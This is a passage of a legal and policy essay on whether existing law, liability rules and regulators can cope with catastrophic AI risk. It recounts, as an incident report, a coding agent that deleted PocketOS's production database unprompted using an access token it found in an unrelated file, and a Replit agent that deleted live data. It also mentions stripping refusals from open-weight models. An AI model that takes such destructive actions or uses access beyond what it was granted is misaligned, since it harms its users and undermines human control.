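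This delay is weak evidence about catastrophic harm, however, because the high-risk rules concern particular uses of AI and AI inside regulated products. The EU did not postpone the duties that cover large-scale dangers, which apply to developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. These developers must address risks such as biological and chemical incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

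### General duties and quick legislatures

Existing law can apply to a new product before a statute is written specifically for it. For example, a company that is careless in making a product can be liable for negligence from the first day of sales. In January 2026 the European Commission used the Digital Services Act, an earlier law on online platforms, to open an investigation into the social network X after its Grok chatbot produced sexualised images of people. The investigation began seven months before the Commission could enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

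Legislators don't have to rewrite a broad standard such as reasonable care each time models improve, because courts can expect more of a developer as its knowledge and tools get better. The standard is less suited to the rapid spread of AI use. A company may not know what reasonable care requires until courts have decided some cases, and by then millions of people may be using its product. The standard also doesn't help interrupt an incident, because a negligence claim normally comes after the harm.

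Some legislatures have also been quick. A California senator introduced the state's law on frontier models in January 2025, and the governor signed it that September, although he had vetoed a stricter bill the year before. New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier laws. Congress has been much slower. Saxena reports that by mid-September 2026, eleven AI bills had cleared a House committee but none had reached the floor. Representative Obernolte called it "a frustratingly slow process". If passed, the federal safety bill would replace the three states' frontier laws, so those laws may not last.

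California took nine months to the EU's 64, which shows that a legislature can keep up with models better than the EU's example suggests, even if the horizon doubled about twice in those nine months. This partly answers the pacing problem. Collingridge's dilemma remains, because a legislature that acts early has less experience to draw on. Legislating faster also doesn't address how fast people adopt AI or how fast an accident unfolds.

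### How fast use spreads

Businesses have adopted AI more slowly than models have improved. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of firms using AI, measured by the same US Census Bureau question, rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. METR's horizon doubles about twice in that time. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, a newsletter on technology and growth, argues that a record score alone will not persuade large companies to hand control to AI.

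Individuals have adopted AI much faster than firms. Saxena reports that an OpenAI executive said in September 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT's release, that more than a billion people regularly use the company's products. The Census figure is also a crude measure of exposure, because it counts a firm that drafts emails with a chatbot the same as one whose agents can change its databases.

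Slow adoption by businesses addresses the concern about how fast AI spreads, at least for disasters that require widespread dependence on it. A faulty agent that could shut down power companies will do less damage if few of them have installed it, and the first to do so may find the fault before the rest follow. But slow adoption does not slow the improvement of models, and it offers little protection against deliberate misuse, because an attacker can use a new model on the day of its release.

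### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The company's founder, Crane, gives a first-hand account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in a test version of the system when it found a mismatch in the login details. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

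To do this, the agent needed an access token, which works like a password for programs. It found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but Railway also accepted it for other commands, including deletion. The agent sent one command, and Railway deleted the live data and the backups stored alongside it. Crane says the command took nine seconds, but he doesn't say how long the agent spent searching for a token.

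Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. By then PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup, and customers had been arriving to collect cars when the rental firms had no record of their bookings. On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, and confirms the agent, the token and the command, but not the nine-second figure.

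No court could have acted in that time. A US federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day, but only after someone notices the danger and asks for one. The median federal civil case that goes to trial gets there about three years after filing. Even when people see a danger coming, a full ruling can come too late. In 2008, opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, asked the European Court of Human Rights to stop it from starting up because they feared it could destroy the Earth. The court refused an interim order, and a spokesperson said a decision on the merits could take several years.

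This comparison is a weaker argument against relying on the law than it seems, because a fast incident rules out only the safeguards that have to work while it is happening. A car crash also takes less than nine seconds, and the law deals with crashes through driving tests, speed limits and vehicle standards beforehand, and through lawsuits afterwards.

AI was not the main reason the deletion was so quick, either. A person with the same token could have sent the same command, and Railway would have carried it out just as fast. Railway's website already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the programming interface that the agent used did not. Railway added the same delay to the interface within days, according to Abdelwahab. The agent contributed by sending a destructive command that nobody wanted, with no person in a position to hesitate before it was sent.

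A fast response matters more when the same accident can happen in many places. Suppose a fault in a popular agent causes ten deletions an hour across all its customers. A vendor that notices and switches the agent off within ten minutes limits the total to about two, while one that takes 30 hours allows about 300. Responding quickly reduces the total harm even though nobody can stop any single deletion. But if the first incident is itself a catastrophe and is over before anyone can react, only precautions taken beforehand can help. An engineered pandemic, by contrast, would spread over weeks or months, so health authorities could still limit the damage after the release.

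In July 2025, before the PocketOS deletion, an agent from Replit, another software company, deleted a customer's live data. Replit's chief executive said the company had begun separating test databases from live ones automatically and was improving its tools for undoing changes (Fortune, 2025). Nine months later, Railway's interface still carried out deletions immediately. Each company fixed its own product soon after the harm, but Replit's fix did not protect Railway's customers. An industry standard or an insurer's conditions might have spread such precautions from Replit to Railway, and would have had months rather than seconds to do so.

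## Whether a technology with many uses escapes existing rules

A hospital, a bank and a biology laboratory can all use the same language model, but different laws govern medicine, lending and dangerous pathogens. According to the breadth premise, these laws can therefore each cover a general-purpose model only partly, or not at all.

AI has many uses, but it is also broad in other ways. Many parties share control of it. One company trains a model, another adapts it, a third builds it into a product, and a customer decides what the product may do. Many organizations also depend on the same few models, so a single fault could cause losses at thousands of them at once.

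Regulators can handle a technology with many uses as long as their powers cover the activity in question. Shared control is harder, because a regulator may have power over a hospital but not over the company that could correct the model the hospital uses. Common dependence, where many organizations rely on the same model, is most closely connected with catastrophe because it can turn an ordinary fault into a very large one. An inspector who visits one organization at a time may never notice this dependence.

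### One model in a clinic, a bank and a laboratory

Suppose a company builds a tool for doctors on a frontier model. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. How the FDA treats a product still depends most on its intended use and marketing, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* (2026).

Congress has excluded some software that supports clinical decisions from regulation as medical devices. According to Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the software must, among other conditions, advise a health professional and let that person check the basis for the advice instead of relying mainly on it. The same model could therefore power a regulated device, an unregulated aid for doctors, and a general chatbot that a patient consults at home.

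In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Such a device may accept any question and perform several tasks, which makes its intended use harder to confine (Mondaq, *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, 2026). Many manufacturers build on another company's model and know little about its training data, so they may struggle to tell whether an error came from the device or the model (Mondaq, *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). The supplier may also update the model after the device is on sale (National Law Review, *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices*, 2026).

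Nobody can test every question that a user might ask, so the FDA is considering whether to assess these devices somewhat as medical authorities assess doctors. It would examine a device's knowledge and safety, then confirm that the device performs well in realistic conditions. The agency may also accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. That could be reasonable for errors that injure patients one at a time, but it would be a poor approach to an error that could injure thousands before anyone noticed. The paper imposes no new requirements. It drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

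A bank might use the same model to approve loans or move money. In April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and two other bank regulators revised their guidance on the risks of statistical models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative AI and agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". This gap is less serious than it looks because the guidance sets no enforceable standards even for the models it covers, and banks still have general duties to manage risk.

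The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) describes an approach based on what a system can do inside the bank and how easily someone could reverse its actions. A simple program with authority to start payments may therefore deserve more attention than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The framework creates no new requirements for banks.

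Shared control is also a problem when a bank buys AI from a supplier. The supplier can change the underlying model, or add agents to its product, under a contract the bank signed before those features existed, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations* (2026). The bank could then be running a model it has never tested.

Regulators of laboratory work mostly control materials and people rather than advice. US health and agriculture authorities, for example, register laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens. In *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, Wang and Barocas (2025) trace the steps from harmful intention to biological design, genetic data, live organism and release. Governments can interrupt this sequence by screening orders for biological materials, licensing researchers and enforcing laboratory security.

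These controls work the same way whether the design came from a chatbot or a textbook. But they depend on an attacker needing to obtain something that somebody guards. Wang and Barocas warn that AI might find a way to make a weapon from readily accessible materials, in which case a list of restricted materials would offer little protection.

None of these US agencies has general authority over the model. The FDA can keep a device off the market and the OCC can press a bank to improve its controls, but neither can order the developer to retrain the model or withdraw it from every other customer. By contrast, the European Commission can test general-purpose models and fine their developers, and California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier developers. So there is a gap among US federal regulators of particular sectors, but the technology's breadth doesn't make it unavoidable.

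Many organizations' dependence on the same supplier is easier to miss. In October 2026 US bank regulators were asking banks what limits they placed on agents and how they could shut them down, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). Its sources also said that banks might need to pay more attention to their dependence on outside technology companies. A bank can plan to switch suppliers if its model fails, but if a hundred banks with that plan lose the same model on the same day, the other suppliers may not have enough computing capacity for all of them. Hospitals may need that capacity too, and bank examiners are not responsible for tracking hospitals' demand.

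But concentration also makes oversight easier in one way, because a government would have only a handful of companies to deal with. Wang and Barocas note that the few companies supplying the most widely used models have great market power and keep control over the systems they release.

### Rules written for a known purpose

Before ChatGPT, regulators dealt mainly with predictive AI, which a developer trains for a specific task, such as estimating whether a borrower will repay a loan. Developers train generative systems without a specific task in mind, and people find uses for them afterwards. Wang and Barocas identify four differences between the two that weaken rules designed for predictive systems.

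The generality of generative models makes them hard to cover with a single set of rules. Predictive systems for hiring, lending and choosing tenants raise similar concerns about discrimination and explanation, so the same rules can cover them all. A generative model, by contrast, might write a children's story or a computer program, and those uses have little in common except the model. A legislator who wants a single rule for every use therefore tends to regulate technical features, such as the amount of computation used in training. Wang and Barocas call the result "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

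General-purpose models are also harder to test. An evaluator can test a loan model by setting aside some past loans, having the model predict which borrowers repaid, and comparing the predictions with what happened. With a general-purpose model, there is no single right answer to check against, and performance changes with the instructions the model receives and any further training. An audit required before release may therefore be a poor guide to how the model behaves in a particular product.

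Wang and Barocas apply this objection to a vetoed California bill that would have required developers to assess whether a model could cause or enable critical harm. The objection seems stronger for ordinary harms than for catastrophic ones. Measuring discrimination in hiring requires knowing how an employer will use the model, but AISI could measure whether a model was able to take over a simulated network without knowing who might use it that way. However, such a test can't measure how likely the harm is.

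Generative AI also raises issues in areas of law that predictive AI seldom touched, including copyright, defamation and the control of biological and nuclear weapons. Each area has its own doctrines and experts. This is at least as much a problem for a single AI agency as for existing law, because the agency would need expertise in subjects as different as copyright and pathogens.

The remaining difference between predictive systems and general-purpose models is the long chain of companies between training and use. The developer of a predictive system usually knows what it is for and often works with the customer. The developer of a general-purpose model may not know how it will be used, and courts generally hesitate to hold the maker of a general tool responsible for what others do with it. Wang and Barocas compare these developers to telephone manufacturers, who aren't liable for crimes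 that people plan by phone. Liability law can divide responsibility between the maker of a car and the maker of its brakes because the brakes remain a separate part. But once one company has further trained another's model, nobody can separate their contributions, which makes it difficult to prove who caused a harm.

Despite these differences, Wang and Barocas prefer rules on uses and consequences to rules on the technology in general, partly because companies find ways around technical definitions. When the European Union regulated crops modified with recombinant DNA, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which also changed the plants' genes but fell outside the definition. A threshold based on the computing power used in training could miss a dangerous model that needed little and include a harmless climate model that needed a lot.

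They would, however, accept a rule on the technology itself if rules on its uses can't practically deal with the risk, if the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and if the benefits exceed the harms. They think catastrophic misuse may qualify, because a response after the event may be too late. Their article therefore gives less support than its list of differences suggests to the premise that a technology with many uses escapes existing rules. They find that sector regulation needs new tools and better expertise, and they reserve special treatment of the models for a small class of dangers.

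### Harms that leave no plaintiff

Another way to look for gaps is to invent cases and ask whether the victims could win. In 2023, a team of computer scientists and a legal scholar did this for US law. At a workshop, they asked experts in computer security, machine learning, language processing and law how people might use future AI systems and whom those systems would affect. They used the answers to write five scenarios, then worked out which claims a victim could bring under the Constitution, federal statutes and some state laws. Three outside legal experts commented on the analysis.

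In one scenario, a free tutoring program gradually encourages hostility towards gay and transgender people, and some students attack people at a parade. The victims could sue their attackers, but the team found few promising claims against the company. The constitutional guarantee of equal protection does not bind private firms. Defamation law protects individuals and very small groups, so it would not cover a program's unfair descriptions of millions of people. The best claim was that the company had designed a defective product, but the victims would have to show that the program, and not the students' own decisions, had caused the attacks.

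Courts usually require a particular person with a particular injury, so when harm is spread across many people, there is often no one who can sue. If a program makes a million people slightly more hostile to a minority, members of that minority may be worse off, yet none may be able to identify an injury that the program caused.

The team found that laws written for a particular technology worked best. In another scenario, a company makes a sexual replica of someone's former partner without the partner's consent. California's deepfake law and Illinois's biometric data law offered a remedy, but only to people those states' laws protect.

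This method can find gaps but can't show how common they are, since the team chose scenarios to illustrate threats and predicted rulings that no court had made. Some of the gaps also have little to do with AI, since a company that employed human tutors to spread the same hostility could use most of the same defences. None of the five scenarios comes near the House draft's threshold for catastrophe, and a much larger harm, such as an attack that blacked out several cities, would leave many potential plaintiffs.

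The missing plaintiff matters for catastrophe mainly before the harm happens. Suppose that releasing a model adds a one-in-10,000 chance of an attack that kills a million people. The expected number of deaths is

$$10^{-4} \times 10^{6} = 100,$$

but on the day of release nobody has an injury to take to court. If the attack never comes, nobody ever will. In the meantime, the courts influence the company mostly through its fear of a later lawsuit, and it may discount that heavily when the chance is so small.

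### Offenders whom the law does not deter

Criminal law already covers the worst uses of AI. Making a biological weapon, for example, is a crime whether the instructions came from a library or a chatbot. But in *AI Insight Forum*, a statement to the US Senate, Arnold (2023) argues that liability is not enough to deter people who know they are breaking the law.

A simple economic model of crime helps to explain why. Suppose an offender expects a gain of $b$, puts the chance of punishment at $p$, and regards the punishment as equivalent to a loss of $F$. The threat deters him only if

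$$pF > b.$$

A fraudster who expects to gain $200,000 and sees a 1% chance of punishment will go ahead unless the punishment seems worse to him than losing $20 million. Harsher sentences can make punishment seem only so much worse, so better detection may do more. But detection won't deter someone who intends to die in the attack or welcomes prison as martyrdom, because punishment is almost no loss to him. Police may still stop him by discovering the plot.

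Attackers who operate from another country can have very little chance of being punished. The security company CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that a person in China had probably used a Chinese-developed agent and Anthropic's Claude Code to hack South Korean banks, according to Khaleej Times. Hacking a bank was already illegal, but South Korea has to identify the attacker and bring them to court, which would be just as hard if they had written all the code without AI. AI worsens the problem to the extent that it allows more people to attempt such attacks.

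Arnold proposes putting more responsibility on companies that the attacker depends on, since they have assets to lose and can often prevent the misuse. Developers would be strictly liable for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. At present, a court may decide that a criminal's deliberate act relieves the developer of liability to the victim.

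This approach works best while the developer controls the model. The developer loses that control when other people obtain the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Arnold notes that Meta's LLaMA model leaked one week after the company announced it. A court can order a company to stop distributing weights, but the order won't remove copies already on computers around the world. People with copies can also train the model to stop refusing harmful requests, as the researchers in the 1918 influenza experiment did.

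AISI estimates that the best open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed ones in cyber ability. This lag limits what control over closed models can achieve, because if a developer keeps a dangerous cyber skill from the public, attackers may be able to download a model with a comparable skill about half a year later. The delay is still valuable if software owners use it to repair the flaws that the closed model can find. The delay may be different in biology.

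Penalties for losing control of weights could also backfire. Arnold points out that if the law punished a company for having its weights stolen but not for publishing them, the company could avoid liability by publishing. Yet publication is a major source of innovation, so Arnold suggests limiting strict liability to the largest developers or offering protection to those who meet set conditions.

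### The case for technology-neutral law

Defenders of existing law reply that it governs conduct, and that the tool seldom matters. Frank Easterbrook, an American judge, made this argument about the internet in 1996. He said that a special law of cyberspace made no more sense than a "law of the horse", and that lawyers should improve general rules and apply them to the new technology. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, replied that general rules may not be enough when a technology has changed fundamentally and the consequences are severe. *Unsettled Law* (Atkinson and Morrison, 2024) recounts the dispute and observes that both approaches survived. Courts applied ordinary contract and tort law to the internet, while Congress passed special laws on matters such as children's privacy online.

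In *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, Lyons (2025) applies Easterbrook's argument to AI. A job applicant rejected because of his race suffers the same harm whether the cause was a prejudiced manager, a faulty spreadsheet or a badly designed algorithm. Lyons argues that special liability for the algorithm would discourage employers from using it even where it would be fairer than the manager, and that compliance costs would burden small firms more than large ones. He prefers the approach of Massachusetts, whose attorney general issued advice on how existing consumer, discrimination and data security laws apply to AI. He also praises Utah, where a business can't defend itself against a consumer protection claim by blaming its AI. But Utah also requires businesses to disclose that they are using generative AI with consumers, so even an approach he praises includes a rule specific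 to AI.

Existing rules can work well against misuse of AI, as a case from New Hampshire shows. In January 2024, two days before the state's presidential primary, thousands of voters received calls in which an AI-generated copy of President Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. By the end of September, the Federal Communications Commission had fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant responsible, $6 million for falsifying the number that appeared on people's phones. The law he broke was more than a decade old and had nothing to do with AI. The commission could identify him, and it didn't need authority over the company that made the voice software. The success was incomplete, because a jury later acquitted Kramer of state criminal charges.

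The death of Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son shows the limits of a legal remedy that comes only after the harm. He had heavily used a role-playing chatbot from Character.AI before he died by suicide in February 2024. Garcia sued for wrongful death, a kind of claim that long predates chatbots, and the company and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* (2026). Existing law let her sue, but no payment could repair the loss. The settlement also left open whether a court would have held either company liable.

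A liability rule specific to AI would have applied just as late, because it too would have required an injury first. A safety requirement that applied before the product went on sale might have helped, and legislators could write one for any product that forms close relationships with children, whatever technology it uses. Technology-neutral law can therefore apply before an injury as well as after one. But someone must first decide which products need checking, and regulators who look only at intended use may overlook a chatbot that its maker sells as entertainment.

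After a first tragedy on this scale, companies and legislatures can at least act to protect the next child. Lyons's argument relies on this kind of correction. He writes that if AI exposes a gap in the law, the fault is with the law, and legislators can fix it. But an engineered pandemic could kill millions of people before legislators could change the law.

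## Proving that a developer is liable

The threat of a lawsuit makes a developer more careful only if the developer thinks it could lose, which depends on what a victim would have to prove. Suppose a criminal gang uses a developer's AI agent to break into a hospital network. The hospitals lose their records and monitoring systems for a week, and patients die. Nobody can find the gang, so one patient's daughter sues the developer for releasing the agent without a filter that might have blocked the attack.

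According to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, ordinary negligence is the only kind of liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States. The daughter would have to prove four things.

| Element | What she must show | Main evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | The developer had to take care to protect people like her father | Research and test results that made the danger foreseeable | Partly public, partly the developer |
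| Breach | A reasonable developer would have used the filter | Design records, internal warnings, the filter's cost | Mostly the developer |
| Causation | The filter would have prevented the death | Logs of the gang's use, the model itself, hospital records | The developer and the hospital |
| Damage | Her father died, and she suffered a loss the law recognises | Medical and financial records | The daughter and the hospital |

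She has good access to evidence only on damage, which the developer is unlikely to dispute.

### Duty, and the losses it leaves out

Physical injury makes duty easier to establish. Under Florida law, a duty arises when someone's activity creates a general and foreseeable risk to others and that person can control the risk. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied this rule to the chatbot app that Megan Garcia blames for her son's death. The defendants argued that they had no special relationship with the boy. The court held that releasing the app to the public was enough to create a duty, if Garcia's allegations were true. The hospital case is harder because a criminal's deliberate act came between the release and the death.

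Negligence law imposes a duty to avoid purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan calls the result a "remedial black hole". If a developer's carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a customer, for example, the customer may have no negligence claim against anyone. The same rule could prevent victims of a large cyberattack from recovering much of its cost. A shop that can't take card payments for a week loses sales but suffers no property damage. A developer that worries only about lawsuits would therefore underestimate the harm.

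Ramakrishnan wants courts to fill this gap by borrowing from criminal law and the law on deliberate wrongs. Developers would have a duty to take care not to release agents that do what the law forbids people to do. He prefers this to vicarious liability, which would treat the developer somewhat like an employer answering for an employee.

### The price of a precaution

In January 1944 a barge broke loose in New York harbour, struck a tanker and sank. The man in charge of the barge had been ashore for 21 hours. Three years later, in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, Judge Learned Hand explained how to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless. He compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. When a precaution reduces a risk without removing it, the comparison becomes

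$$B < \Delta P \times L,$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $\Delta P$ is the reduction in the probability of the loss, and $L$ is the size of the loss. If the inequality holds, leaving out the precaution is negligent.

Suppose the hospital filter costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a $500 million loss by one percentage point. It prevents an expected loss of

$$0.01 \times \$500\text{ million} = \$5\text{ million},$$

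so a reasonable developer would install it.

The burden can include costs to other people. A filter that stops criminals from finding software flaws may also stop hospital engineers from finding and fixing them. If blocking the engineers costs the public $4 million, the full burden is $6 million and leaving out the filter is reasonable. Ramakrishnan considers accounting for benefits to others one of negligence's main advantages over stricter rules.

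### When nobody can estimate the probability

Hand put no numbers into his formula, and nobody may have reliable ones for a new kind of catastrophe. The developer's expert might testify that the filter would have cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, making it worth $500,000, while the daughter's expert might say two points, making it worth $10 million. Without a record of similar attacks, the jury has little to check either figure against. The jurors also know that the attack happened, which may make it seem more predictable than it was.

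The daughter doesn't need an exact probability, though. She needs to show only that the reduction was greater than the break-even point:

$$\Delta P > \frac{B}{L} = \frac{\$2\text{ million}}{\$500\text{ million}} = 0.4\text{ percentage points}.$$

The break-even point falls as the possible loss grows. A $2 million precaution against a $50 billion loss breaks even if it cuts the chance of that loss by one in 25,000, so a court could require it even if the experts disagreed widely. But a delay in releasing the model that costs the developer $1 billion would have to cut the chance of the same loss by two percentage points, and I doubt any expert could show that it would. Courts can therefore handle uncertainty better when deciding whether a developer should have adopted a cheap safeguard than when deciding whether it should have released the model at all.

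Courts often compare a company with its competitors instead of calculating whether a precaution was justified. This helps the plaintiff if other developers use a filter that the defendant omitted, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, and all of them might omit it. The developer might still lose in that case. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand ruled that tugboats without working radios were unseaworthy, even though most tug owners did not supply them, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

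### Whether the precaution would have worked

Proving that the developer was careless is not enough. The daughter also has to show that her father would probably have lived if the developer had been careful, and the formula can make a precaution obligatory without making this likely. Suppose the filter would have reduced the risk of an attack from 3% to 2%. That is the same one-point reduction as before, so omitting the filter was negligent. But if the filter only prevents attacks and never causes them, the share of attacks it would have prevented is

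$$\frac{3\% - 2\%}{3\%} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

If she has only these statistics, she loses, because the attack would probably have happened anyway. The same is true of any precaution that removes less than half the risk. This is a problem for Kolt's advice to use several independent layers of protection, since each layer may be worthwhile but too weak for a victim to prove that its absence mattered. Her claim could still succeed if logs showed that the filter would have caught this particular gang.

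English courts have sometimes relaxed the requirement. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven*, several employers had exposed workers to asbestos, and scientists could not identify whose asbestos had caused the disease. The court required proof only that an employer's breach had materially increased the risk. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers that studies how English law applies to new technology, thinks judges might take a similar approach when a model is too opaque for anyone to establish what would otherwise have happened. But English courts have mostly confined *Fairchild* to asbestos disease, so the daughter couldn't count on it.

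The taskforce also suggests filling gaps with experiments, and AI is unusually suited to this because the same test can be repeated many times. An expert could give the model the gang's instructions a thousand times with the filter and a thousand times without it. But the expert would need the same version of the model, which the developer may have retired. The experiment also can't show what the gang would have done after a refusal. The developer would probably argue that the gang could have switched to an open-weight model, and that argument gets stronger as open-weight models catch up with closed ones.

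### The UK statement

The taskforce published these views in July 2026 in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, after a public consultation. It considered people who had not deliberately caused harm, which would include a careless developer whose model a criminal misused. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) reports the taskforce's main conclusion that English law is a "well-developed flexible common law system" that can adapt to AI according to the facts of each case.

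The more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable, according to Pinsent Masons. Developers could also be liable for creating a "source of danger", according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law*. Both points would help a plaintiff. However, developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harms, and misuse by an independent criminal can break the chain of causation, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* (2026).

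A frontier developer may find it hard to argue that the worst harms were unforeseeable. OpenAI and Anthropic have published thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, which a court could treat as evidence that the companies foresaw the danger, though not that they handled it badly.

The statement doesn't bind any judge, and the taskforce behind it had some reason for optimism, because it is an industry-led body whose task is to promote the use of English law for technology, as Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*. Its claim that the law can adapt is also a prediction, since English courts have yet to decide the hard cases. Flexibility may not be enough where the wording of a statute is the obstacle. Whittaker reports that software on its own probably falls outside the Consumer Protection Act 1987, the main British law on defective products, though the Law Commission is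 reviewing the Act.

### Tracing responsibility through many companies

The gang's agent may have passed through several firms before the attack. Each firm can blame the others, or blame the model for behaving in a way nobody chose. But *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) argues that people make choices at every stage of a model's life cycle, and that courts can trace those choices without deciding whether a machine has intentions.

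He divides the process into five layers. In the first, someone chooses the objective the system will optimise. In the second, the developer selects the training data and corrects the model's behaviour. A deployer then decides who may use the system and with what safeguards, and the user gives it instructions. The last layer is monitoring, which includes acting on signs of harm. At each layer, a court would ask whether the choice belonged to a particular party, whether it caused a foreseeable harm, and what share of the responsibility that party should therefore bear.

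This approach can work even when a model's outputs are unpredictable. Hilbert compares a model to a die whose maker can't predict a particular roll but chose the number of sides. Suppose the die has six sides and any five identical rolls in a row would injure someone. The chance of this in five rolls is $(1/6)^4$, or about 0.08%. (Hilbert gives 0.01%, which is the chance for one particular number.) If a million people each rolled five times, the maker should expect about 770 injuries, even though it couldn't predict who would be hurt.

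The comparison to a die works well for harms that recur often enough for a company to count. For example, OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, which Hilbert converts to about 630,000 people. The comparison works less well for a catastrophe that has never happened, because nobody knows how likely it is.

Tracing people's choices is also not enough to establish liability. People make choices at every stage of producing a kitchen knife, but courts rarely hold the manufacturer liable for a stabbing. As in any negligence case, the harder questions are whether the harm was foreseeable and whether the developer took reasonable care. Hilbert suggests that adequate warnings could shift responsibility for an open-weight model from its developer to those who deploy and use it. After a catastrophe, those parties might be a criminal gang that can't be found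 and a small company that can't afford to pay damages.

He acknowledges four gaps: dividing blame among many contributors, proving fault inside an opaque model, dealing with behaviour that appears after release, and the slowness of lawsuits. To divide blame, he points to the US Superfund law on polluted land, which makes contributors pay unless they can show that their share was smaller. He also wants to shift resources from preventive safety to monitoring and quick compensation after release, which would be a poor choice for a model that could help start a pandemic.

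### When the developer holds the evidence

US procedure lets a plaintiff demand documents from the company she is suing. Ramakrishnan expects that victims of egregious behaviour by a model will usually find enough evidence to reach a jury, but he worries about the cost of doing so. If the daughter needs expensive experts to search millions of records, the developer can offer her a smaller settlement, or she may never sue.

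His remedy is a "behavioral malfunction" doctrine, under which a jury could infer carelessness from a chatbot's behaviour, such as encouraging a child to commit suicide, without expert evidence about its training. Courts already allow similar inferences from some accidents. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it was careful. Hilbert proposes something close to this, a presumption that a system was defective if it causes a foreseeable kind of harm. The developer could rebut the presumption by showing that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.

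These proposals are better suited to accidents than to misuse. An agent that deletes a hospital's records unprompted has clearly malfunctioned, but one that finds a software flaw for a user who claims to be a security engineer may have done what its developer intended. If the gang had removed the safeguards from an open-weight model, the model's obedience would be little evidence of whether the original developer had been careful.

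Liability can also discourage developers from looking for danger. A test showing that a model can attack hospitals may be useful for safety, but it would also be a plaintiff's best evidence against the developer. Deliberate ignorance is not a safe defence, because negligence covers risks that a company *should* have known about. But if the developer never ran the test, the plaintiff would have to prove what it would have found. Ramakrishnan defends negligence against the other liability rules, but because of this problem he calls relying on lawsuits alone to govern frontier AI "in certain respects perverse". He wants regulators or neutral experts to check that developers investigate their models' risks.

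### Product liability and *Garcia*

A product liability claim can avoid some of these problems. The plaintiff has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but may not have to show that the maker was careless. But if the complaint is about a product's design, courts often ask whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer, which requires much of the same evidence as a negligence claim.

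Garcia first had to establish that Character.AI was a product. The companies argued that it was a service and that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred her claims. Courts generally don't treat words and ideas as products, but in May 2025 the court let Garcia's product claims proceed so far as they concerned defects in the app's design rather than its ideas. She had complained, for example, that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content and had characters that imitated human mannerisms. On free speech, the court said only that it was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

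The court was deciding whether the case could continue, so it had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true. The companies later agreed to settle her case and four related ones, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no higher court reviewed the reasoning. Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like this might give plaintiffs false hope. However, a related argument has since succeeded before a jury. Hilbert reports a verdict against Meta and Google in a case about the design of Instagram and YouTube, though neither is a generative AI product. No state court had clearly settled whether software is a product when Ramakrishnan wrote.

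Liability for a catastrophe could depend heavily on the distinction between design and ideas. The hospital agent took an action, so a complaint about its missing filter looks like a complaint about design. If a model instead explained how to grow a virus, the developer would argue that the harm came from information, like the contents of a textbook. The victims would reply that the design was defective because it failed to block the explanation. *Garcia* gives them some support but doesn't settle the dispute.

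Product liability also generally requires a commercial sale or distribution. Ramakrishnan notes that it may not cover a model that causes harm while its developer is still testing it, a stolen model, or many open-weight releases. These are among the most feared routes to catastrophe. Negligence claims can cover all three because they don't require a sale.

### Europe's two directives

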